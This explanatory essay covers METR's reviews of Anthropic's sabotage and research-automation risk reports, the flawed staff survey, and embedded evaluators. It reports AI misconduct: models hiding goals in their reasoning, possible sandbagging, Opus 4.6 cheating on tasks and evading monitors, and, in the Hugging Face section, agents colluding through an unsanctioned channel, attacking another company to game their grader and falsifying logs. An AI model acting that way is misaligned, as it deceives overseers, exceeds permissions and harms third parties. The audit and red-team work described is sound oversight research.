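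### The answer that Anthropic corrected

In its checklist answers, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised the report to acknowledge that training probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning.

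Anthropic attributed the mistake to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only in response to METR's questions. It said it had moved away from this kind of training in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and that working with METR had sped up some of the changes.

The correction weakened Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not be hiding its motives. Anthropic had argued that the model would need to plan the deception without writing down any of the plan, which seemed very unlikely given how unreliable the model was. METR objected that keeping quiet about a goal may not require a plan. The model might do it naturally or learn it in training, especially if the training discouraged it from writing about such goals. METR considered this a significant issue, though it still thought Opus 4 was unlikely to be deceiving anyone in this way.

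Anthropic's original checklist answer was wrong, and METR discovered the error through a follow-up question. This depended on Anthropic's cooperation, because METR would probably have had no way to detect the error if the company had repeated its first answer.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two similar technical errors that came later and exposed models' reasoning to the system that rewards them in training. One affected a very small number of training episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training. The other affected about 8% of the episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, also discusses the subject.

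Readers of the essay disagreed about how much harm the larger fault had done. The fault was limited to computer use, office work and a few science and engineering tasks. One commenter argued that a grader in these areas would check only whether the model had completed the task, so the reasoning would not affect the reward. Another replied that an automated grader could easily penalize a model for writing that it intended to cheat. An outsider would need to see the graders' instructions to settle the question.

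A checklist cannot reveal a fault that the developer doesn't know about, but an inspection of the training records might. If a fault affects 8% of episodes, a reviewer who examines 100 at random has over a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one affected episode. The essay suggests a check of this size, although the reviewer would have to know what to look for. The smaller fault affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of including one.

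### The compute estimates

Anthropic also cited its experience with Sonnet 3.7, which had been widely used without any sign of attempted sabotage. It thought Opus 4 was similar enough for this experience to be relevant. This argument would fail if Opus 4 were a much bigger advance than it appeared.

To show that the report still applied to a new model, Anthropic estimated the increase in "effective compute", the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improvements in training methods. Anthropic considered the report no longer applicable if effective compute in pretraining had increased fivefold.

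METR asked how Anthropic had calculated its estimate and at first received little information. Anthropic later explained how it had estimated the effect of better methods. It also gave METR details on whether Opus 4's final score on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, matched predictions made early in the model's reinforcement learning. METR could not directly verify the estimates.

Whether an increase in effective compute exceeds Anthropic's limit can depend on the developer's estimate of how much more efficient its methods have become. Suppose a developer uses three times as much computation as before and also improves its methods. If it estimates that the new methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has increased sixfold, which is above the limit. If it estimates that they are 1.5 times as efficient, the increase is 4.5 times, which is below the limit. An auditor could check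 the threefold increase against computing records, but the efficiency figure depends on the developer's own experiments.

METR had evidence besides the estimate. It had already measured the time horizons of Opus 4 and 4.1 on its own software tasks, and a dramatic jump in ability would probably have been visible there. The public had less evidence because Anthropic left the figure out of the published report, though at METR's suggestion Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate. METR said that these details about differences between models were the only omissions that mattered to its assessment.

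### How METR graded each claim

METR graded each claim in Anthropic's report separately. It judged adequacy of information by whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly and whether a little more information could resolve any ambiguity. It judged analytical rigour by whether the reasoning supported the claim and whether Anthropic had expressed the right amount of confidence. It also stated whether it agreed with the claim, taking into account evidence from other sources.

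The grades for information and rigour depend on the most serious issue that METR found:

| Severity | Meaning | Resulting grade |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion | "Sufficient" |
| Significant | Creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the main conclusion | "Non-critical" in 2025, "Significant issue(s)" in 2026 |
| Critical | Likely to affect the main conclusion | "Critical" |

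An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, and METR found no critical ones. The drop in the number of issues doesn't measure exactly how much Anthropic improved its report, because METR also added some new issues and Anthropic settled others in conversation or in writing.

Ten of the twelve remaining issues are about rigour and the other two are about missing information. Confidential access may explain this, because a developer can often supply a missing fact within days, while fixing a weak argument may require new experiments.

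METR agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks but disputed some of Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) as a sign of limited ability. METR thought this was barely evidence. It also thought a very expensive setup, such as running the model 1,000 times and taking a vote, might make Opus 4 reliable on hour-long software tasks. Even then, METR expected the model to be far below the ability it would need for sabotage.

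Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether a misaligned model would benefit from pretending to be weak. Anthropic thought it would not, because the company gives an unreliable model fewer opportunities to do harm. METR replied that the model might still hide its abilities, either to wait for a better opportunity or to mislead researchers about how fast AI was advancing.

The most important missing information was how Anthropic had decided the level of complexity a plan would need to sabotage its safety research or poison its training data. METR pointed out that this level depends on the company's precautions, and that without any, current systems could conceivably carry out sabotage. METR also asked Anthropic to say more clearly which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

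Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews by METR and the internal team, but did not endorse every concern. They thought more discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish rather than wait for consensus.

The grading scheme makes it easy to see where the argument is weak, but its severity levels can mislead. METR defines severity by how much an issue affects the main conclusion, so a reviewer who is already confident that a model is harmless will rarely find a critical issue, even in a very poor argument. Readers need the grades for individual claims as well as the overall verdict. This was especially important in 2026, when METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with one of the main claims behind it.

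### The 2026 review

Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, it explains that it made this promise to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities" to comply with its policy. The report makes four main claims:

1. Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals.
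2. Its alignment tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Limits on the model's ability to reason out of sight and carry out long plans, together with Anthropic's safeguards, make it very difficult for the model to do ambitious harm.

METR received the unredacted draft on 11 February 2026. It asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some of which led to several rounds of messages. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. METR then published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February draft, and an updated version, which covers the revised report. METR recommends the first version to readers because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

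Publishing both versions, rather than only the final review, shows what the developer changed after criticism. METR also published both versions of its next review of an Anthropic report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

For 2026, METR states how many issues it removed. The totals in this table come from counting the entries in the two versions:

| | 2025 review | 2026 review |
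|---|---|---|
| Time from first draft to last version reviewed | 67 days | 20 days |
| Significant issues | 6, then 3 | 8, then 6 |
| Minor issues | 17, then 9 | 15, then 9 |
| Lowest level of agreement with a claim | "Mostly agree" | "Uncertain" |
| Assurance checklist | Yes | METR mentions none |
| Staff interviews | One | METR mentions none |

One of the two significant issues that METR removed was about where dangerous goals come from. Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning, and METR objected that such goals could also arise earlier in training. The other issue was that Anthropic had not clearly stated which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR preferred a statement that someone could test.

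The six minor issues mostly concerned loose wording or unexplained steps. For example, Anthropic asserted that poisoned training data would struggle to compete with a significant amount of clean data, which METR didn't think was obviously true. METR had not objected when Anthropic used the same sentence in 2025.

After these changes, METR raised its rigour grade for the claim about training methods from "Significant issue(s)" to "Sufficient", and its agreement with the claim from "mostly agree" to "agree". Its grades for the other claims stayed the same.

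### The objections that remained

METR remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals. Anthropic's tests relied heavily on invented scenarios, including traps that gave the model a chance to misbehave. METR expected models to recognize that these scenarios were artificial. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognized them or how this affected its behaviour, so good behaviour in the tests was not very informative.

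METR also knew of misbehaviour that the alignment tests had not caught. While measuring time horizons, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough, because METR used different infrastructure and different methods of detecting cheating for the two models. None of this misbehaviour showed that Opus 4.6 had a consistent dangerous goal, but tests that missed it could also have missed more serious problems.

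METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had not established an upper bound on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. A developer that argues from inability has to show the most a model could do, not just what it usually does. METR identified three gaps. Anthropic's main evidence about autonomy was a small staff survey. Anthropic made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. Its tests of whether the model could hide its reasoning did not use strong elicitation, such as training the model to hide it well.

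METR's early results made the last gap more worrying. With written reasoning turned off, Opus 4.5 and other recent models sometimes seemed able to evade monitoring competently. METR had not yet tested Opus 4.6 this way but thought it would probably succeed too.

The inability argument had been easier to make for Opus 4, which attracted attention when it attempted side tasks in SHADE-Arena. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed. Anthropic privately told METR that these experiments had some flaws and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less concerned about the result, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

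Private answers also settled or softened several of METR's objections. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.5 to scan its training tasks for anything that might encourage a model to seek power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. In two cases that remained in the March version, METR completely dropped an objection because of information not in Anthropic's report.

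METR labelled these cases clearly, so readers can see where its judgement depended on private evidence. But it didn't always reveal what Anthropic had said, and it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave each piece of information out. Where the evidence remains private, readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's honesty.

### Why METR still agreed that the risk was low

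METR's agreement in 2025 depended largely on Opus 4's limited capabilities. Even if the model had learned not to mention its goals, it seemed far from able to carry out serious sabotage, and earlier models had shown no sign of trying.

By 2026 this argument was weaker. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability.

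The uneventful use of Opus 4.6 is evidence that partly makes up for the missing upper bound. Many people had been trying to get the most out of the model, and some of them would probably have noticed if it had been far more capable than Anthropic's tests suggested.

It is weaker evidence about the model's goals. Suppose that before release a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. Let q be the chance that a dangerous model would get through its first weeks without a visible incident, and assume that a safe model always would. After quiet weeks, the probability that the model is dangerous is

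0.01q / (0.01q + 0.99)

If a dangerous model would misbehave often, q might be 10%, and the probability falls to about 0.1%. If it would wait for a better opportunity, q might be 90%, and the probability falls only to about 0.9%. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could behave well for months to avoid detection, but considers this very unlikely in current models because it would expect to have seen less successful attempts first.

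Public use also differs from the situation that worries Anthropic most. In 2025 it wrote that a substantial part of the risk came from the use of models within the company, where they have access to research code and large amounts of computing power. A few weeks of public use without incident are little evidence of how a model would behave inside the company.

Evidence from a model's use after release cannot justify the decision to release it. In its 2025 report, Anthropic left out most such evidence about Opus 4 so that its analysis would also apply to later models. A reviewer who had to reach a conclusion before Opus 4.6 was released would have had only the part of the case for it that METR found weaker.

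When it announced the 2025 review, METR also acknowledged that, for many claims, it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith. It said its practices would not withstand a developer that was trying to game the review. Such a developer could answer the checklist narrowly, withhold unfavourable results, and encourage only hand-picked employees to volunteer for interviews. METR expected verification to become more important over time.

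Reviewers could do some verification without a new kind of audit by choosing which training records to read, interviewing employees the company did not suggest, and running the developer's monitors on their own examples. METR's 2025 review included some of this work but still depended mostly on what Anthropic chose to provide. Even an AAL-2 audit, which includes similar checks, would not reliably catch a company that was actively deceiving the auditors.

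## A worked example: a survey of sixteen employees

A developer's evidence can be too weak even when nobody suspects the developer of hiding anything. In March 2026 METR began another review of Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6, this time on whether the model could automate research. Anthropic's case depended mainly on a survey of sixteen employees, so a reader can follow it from the questionnaire to the verdict.

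### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February and covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. One is that AI could do most of the work of scientific research, and speed it up so much that the balance of power within or between nations changes. Anthropic judged the risk of such a catastrophe "very low". Its argument has four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, even after three months of improvements to its tools.
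2. It was therefore not close to automating AI research as a whole.
3. AI research is an early proxy for research in other important fields, so the model was not close to automating those either.
4. A model that cannot fully automate research poses little risk of this kind.

Anthropic had built tests to support the first step, but Opus 4.6 did too well on them. It scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, above the rule-out line of 0.6. Another task was to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental harness. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for a rule-out, and that its decision rested mainly on the survey. It called this rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous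 model".

Anthropic asked sixteen technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools had a more than 50% chance of turning the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the last five to clarify their views, then reported that 0 of 16 believed the model met the threshold.

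Anthropic had not decided in advance what result would rule out the capability. It said only that it would expect a model at the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all parts of the company. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, asked how many yes answers would have compelled Anthropic to act.

### An answer that could mean anything up to 50%

The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Even a unanimous choice of this answer is therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to just under 50%.

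Suppose twelve employees put the chance that the model meets the threshold at 1% and four put it at 30%. The average is about 8%, and the four might know something the others don't. On Anthropic's questionnaire, all sixteen would have ticked "unlikely", and the company could have accurately reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

Working only from the system card, thezvi objected that a 10% chance should count as reaching the threshold, because thinking something unlikely doesn't rule it out. A developer might defend a figure other than 10%, but it can't use a 50% cut-off to show that a risk is very low.

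METR also doubted that employees could judge the probability well. Its randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of such effects, and it was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model guessed the most it could do. Anthropic had deliberately included people in general research and maintenance roles, because heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. But it acknowledged that people without much experience of a model may not have an informed opinion of it. Such errors could go in either direction, so this objection is a reason to trust the survey less, but not evidence that Opus 4.6 was more capable than employees thought.

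The small sample was a lesser problem. If one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model was over the threshold, a random sample of sixteen would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19).

### Leading wording and selective follow-ups

Anthropic titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) was its label for the level of danger it wanted to rule out. At the top, Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" that level. The most important question was in a table about capabilities that an entry-level researcher would have and "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

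METR did not consider it inappropriate to mention the survey's purpose, but thought the title and opening might make employees somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4. The table heading is harder to defend, because it showed employees what the company expected before they answered.

Anthropic followed up with some of the five people who had given higher answers because several of their responses were inconsistent. For example, some thought the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. But people can misread a question in either direction, and Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk.

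Suppose that four of sixteen employees think a model meets the threshold, twelve think it doesn't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Six people answer yes, three of them by mistake, and one person who means yes answers no. If an interviewer contacts only the six, the three who answered yes by mistake change their answers to no, but the mistaken no goes uncorrected. The final count of yes answers is three instead of four, even if the interviewer puts no pressure on anyone.

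thezvi suspected that there had been pressure, and asked whether Anthropic had in effect reminded people how important it was not to say yes. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. After reading Anthropic's summaries of the follow-ups, it had no reason to think the pressure had been strong, but it did not see the conversations themselves.

### The missing answer and the missing word

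One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. But an answer to a different question doesn't show how the person would have answered this one. METR said an accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

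One answer makes little difference to a survey this imprecise. The error matters more as a sign of how carefully Anthropic had summarized its main evidence.

Anthropic had also asked employees about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but left out that word in the Risk Report. This slightly overstated the result, since an employee who thought modest improvements would not be enough might have thought major ones would be. Opus 4.6's results on the code-speedup task suggest that scaffolding can matter a lot. Its best speedup with the standard scaffold was 190-fold, less than half its best with the experimental one.

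### From one job to all of research

Even a perfect survey would have supported only the first step of Anthropic's argument. METR's most important objection to the rest was that research could speed up dramatically before AI fully automates it. AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still decided what to investigate.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 10 deciding what to do and 90 doing it. If a model does the second part twenty times as fast, that part takes 4.5 days and the whole project takes 14.5, which is almost seven times as fast. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because experiments may have to wait for computing power. But the model could still produce a large gain even if employees truthfully said in the survey that it could not completely replace a single researcher.

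Anthropic recognized this possibility elsewhere in the same chapter, where its recommendations for the industry cover models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. It concluded that its models could do neither, but the main survey question was only about replacement.

The median employee in the survey estimated a productivity gain of 100%, or twice as much output. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had reached Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the threshold refers to doubling the overall rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. The most relevant evidence was therefore Anthropic's monitoring of how quickly successive models were improving. Its best estimate was that progress had been relatively steady for about a year, but it had low confidence in this.

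METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. It thought this was probably true, but suggested comparing models with human experts in each field. It did not investigate this deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

### What public readers could have found

A careful reader of the system card and Risk Report could have raised most of these objections without private access. The table includes two issues that METR dropped from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct them.

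| Objection | Severity, according to METR | Could a public reader have raised it? |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "under 50%" | Significant | Mostly: the 50% cut-off was public, but the list of possible answers was not |
| Employees may judge such questions badly | Significant | Yes |
| Research could speed up before full automation | Significant | Yes |
| Anthropic gave no argument for using AI research as a proxy | Significant | Yes |
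| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant, later dropped | No |
| Anthropic followed up only with the five who gave higher answers | Minor | Yes: Anthropic disclosed this in the system card |
| The title and wording were leading | Minor | No |
| There were only sixteen respondents | Minor | Yes |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" | Minor, later dropped | No |

Private access mainly revealed problems with how Anthropic had worded the questionnaire and reported the answers, while the gaps in the reasoning were already visible. A public reader could even have suspected that an answer was missing. Anthropic wrote in the system card that some of the five had been "forecasting an easier or different threshold", which raises the question of whether they ever answered about the intended one.

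### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR published its review in May 2026. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the original report.

METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's record in public use. After months of use, there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how employees used it. METR found these helpful but still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low.

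These two judgements are consistent, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is bad. But the distinction is easy to miss, because a developer with a weak argument and a harmless model can get the same "METR agrees" as one with a strong argument. METR again found no critical issues, but said it would have graded some as critical if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had not supplied enough additional evidence.

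As in the sabotage review, the evidence from months of public use came too late to justify the release. If Opus 4.6 had been able to automate AI research, people might have discovered this only by using it to do so. METR's test results, by contrast, could have supported the decision if someone had run the tests before the release.

Evidence from public use is still relevant to whether Anthropic should keep offering Opus 4.6, but it is much less informative about a more capable successor. METR noted that neither Anthropic's report nor METR's review applied to Claude Mythos Preview. The developer has to decide whether to release each new model based on what it can learn beforehand.

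### Anthropic's precautions and corrections

Anthropic did not rely on the survey alone when it released Opus 4.6. Under its policy at the time, a model that could replace an entry-level researcher required a certain standard of security and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under that standard and published the sabotage report as a precaution. A wrong survey result would therefore have mattered less than it might seem.

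Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, thought these precautions were not enough. He said Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development.

The precautions also don't justify how Anthropic used the survey in the Risk Report, where it supported a rating of "very low" and a chapter of only five pages, compared with 45 on sabotage. Anthropic wrote that it would need to make its reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research.

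METR expected Anthropic to correct the missing answer and restore the word "modest", and said it would publish another review if other changes materially affected its opinions. Anthropic's log of policy updates up to 26 May mentions neither a revised Risk Report nor a reply to METR's objections, although a small correction might not appear there. Anthropic later made a separate correction to the February report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had overlooked the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on its models, and it raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

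### A better questionnaire

METR suggested adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting employees give any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of what model access respondents had and for how long. Beyond the survey, it wanted Anthropic to report measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of its algorithms over time or its spending on AI research.

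A questionnaire along these lines might read:

> 1. Which versions of the model have you used, and for about how many hours in the past month?
> 2. Think of an entry-level researcher on your team. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the model could do all of that person's work today, with existing tools and the same amount of supervision?
> 3. What would that probability be after five engineers had spent three months improving the model's tools?
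> 4. How long would your team need, without AI, to do what it now does in four weeks?
> 5. What has the model done, or failed to do, that most affected your answers?

Specifying five engineers is more precise than saying "modest". Asking how long the team would need without AI can reveal a large speedup even if the model can't replace anyone.

The developer should decide what result would count as a rule-out before sending the questionnaire. For example, it might require a median below 1% on question 3 and no answer above 10%. The twelve answers of 1% and four of 30% would fail this test, and the developer would have to find out why those four people were worried. It should choose respondents at random within each type of job and report heavy users' answers separately. If some answers are unclear, someone with no part in the release decision should contact all the respondents or a random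 selection. The developer should then publish the original answers, any changes and any blanks.

This would give the developer a much better account of what its employees believe, but the employees could still be wrong. To check their judgement, the developer could ask them to predict which of ten specified week-long projects the model will complete, then have the model attempt all ten before release. The results would also be more direct evidence of what the model can do than the survey answers.

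## Observers and evaluators inside the company

When METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, it had to judge the follow-up conversations from the company's own summaries. An evaluator working inside the company could have listened to the conversations themselves. Embedded evaluators can watch the work before the developer selects what to include in its report, so they may learn things that even a well-informed reader of documents would miss.

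### What someone present can attest

An embedded evaluator can find out which tests the company ran and then dropped. Suppose Northgate gave Heron five cyber tests, and a dangerous model would have a 30% chance of scoring below the danger threshold on each. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one low score would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Northgate could then make most dangerous models look safe by publishing only the lowest score. A reviewer with confidential access can ask for a list of every test but has to trust the answer, whereas an evaluator who can search the company's computing records can see which tests the engineers started. Northgate may have had a good reason to drop a test, such as a faulty marking script, so the evaluator should check whether the engineers noticed the fault before or after seeing the score.

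Someone who attends the meetings can also see how the company interpreted its results. Northgate's system card gives only the interpretation its managers settled on. An evaluator at those meetings might have heard the company's network specialist call a score of 28% alarming, and would know whether anyone responded to her concern.

Finally, an evaluator can compare the report with what employees tell each other. If the people who wrote "very low risk" admit in private messages that they have no idea, the report overstates their confidence. A single message is weak evidence, since people joke and think aloud, but the evaluator can ask its writer what they meant. Direct access can also expose honest mistakes. Anthropic's first answer about the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning was wrong because its staff had misunderstood each other. An evaluator with access to the training code could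 have checked that answer, provided they knew where to look.

Even inside the company, evaluators without access to its chat system will miss many discussions, and those who arrive after a decision have to reconstruct it from what people remember. Employees may hold awkward conversations where evaluators can't see them. Evaluators who spend months among friendly colleagues may also come to share their assumptions.

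### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic argues that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. AI developers also know their own risks better than outsiders do, and an examiner who stays can follow a problem as it develops. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

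The biggest difference is authority. Bank examiners work for a government regulator. The bank can't choose them or turn them away, and the regulator can order it to change its behaviour. Anthropic chose METR, invited it in voluntarily and doesn't have to take its advice.

Banks also get far more scrutiny. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate, and decades of experience with the process. He expected METR's six people at Anthropic to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wanted the team to grow as the models become more capable. Bank examiners also have established rules to apply, such as how much capital a bank must hold, while there is no agreed equivalent for the risk that a model will sabotage its developer's research.

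METR has more freedom than a bank examiner to speak publicly about what it finds. Bank regulators generally keep examination findings confidential and pressure the bank in private. METR has no such power over Anthropic, so its influence depends much more on what it can tell the public.

### Testing the companies' own monitoring

Before either company set up a longer programme, METR tried shorter visits. Its Frontier Risk Report came out on 19 May 2026 and covers February and March of that year, according to METR's list of risk assessments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI collaborated on it. The podcast host Wiblin describes it as the first systematic study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them, before outsiders know the models exist.

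For part of this work, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. The tester had to imagine being an evil version of Claude and work out how to launch a "rogue deployment" without getting caught. In a rogue deployment, the model runs outside the company's control. METR had published an account of a three-week exercise of this kind in March. The exercise covered some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its own AI agents, and the tester found several new vulnerabilities.

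The argument in Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 depended partly on the company's safeguards stopping a misaligned model from doing ambitious harm. Someone who reads the report can judge whether the safeguards sound adequate as described, but only someone with access to the running system can try to bypass them.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did similar work at OpenAI that summer. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices that never left the premises. They found several ways for agents to avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They had assessed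 the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

| Visit | People and duration | What they could see | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2026 | One METR tester, three weeks | Some internal monitoring and security systems | Whether a malicious model could escape detection and control |
| OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, three weeks | Internal code and documents; some technical staff | Whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch misbehaving agents |
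| OpenAI, 29 July to 16 August 2026 | Two METR researchers and one from Redwood, six days on site over three visits | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and staff who answered questions | Seven questions about what agents did in the Hugging Face attack, and why |

### Checking OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack

The last visit in the table produced a second public account of a serious incident. OpenAI stated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered another company's systems. The same day, METR published the outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

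The investigators' evidence supports OpenAI's statements about the agents' communication and the attack on Hugging Face. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could also explain the causes in much more detail. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to fool the software that graded their work, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked.

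The investigation did not check OpenAI's account of the later compromise of its own infrastructure, earlier incidents in training, or how the company had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and were not asked to confirm its claims. OpenAI drew on their findings when writing its report, and they worked from data that OpenAI supplied. Agreement between the two accounts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be.

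Agents had researched how to alter the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. The three investigators had far too much data to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

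OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back once to explain how it had assembled the data and once to give them a more complete set of transcripts. On the last visit they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent. The correction was small, but it shows how easily the investigators could have misread the evidence if they had had only two days.

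Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's own proposal for such investigations, which includes interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. The Hugging Face investigation explained in detail what the agents were trying to do, but its scope left much less room to examine how OpenAI came to train agents that would do it.

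### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

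METR received deeper access a month later. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

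Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations with whatever access the company gives them. Those in the second receive more information, and those in the third have access like an employee's. Evaluators in the two higher tiers also have more freedom to publish. New partners get less access until they have shown that they are competent and can keep secrets. METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, was the only evaluator in the third tier that October.

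| Evaluator | People and timing | What they may see | What they assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (third tier) | Six people, from October 2026 | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessors do, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | The level of risk, incidents and the company's practices |
| SecureBio (first tier) | One review, under way in October 2026 | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report |
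| Accenture and Faculty | Announced in September 2026, still at an early stage in October | Less than METR at this stage | Models' abilities and alignment, and whether safeguards withstand attack |

METR's task is unusually broad because its team can examine whether Anthropic follows its own procedures as well as whether a particular model is safe. The team has six people, so it will have to choose carefully what to examine, but it can change direction when it finds something unexpected.

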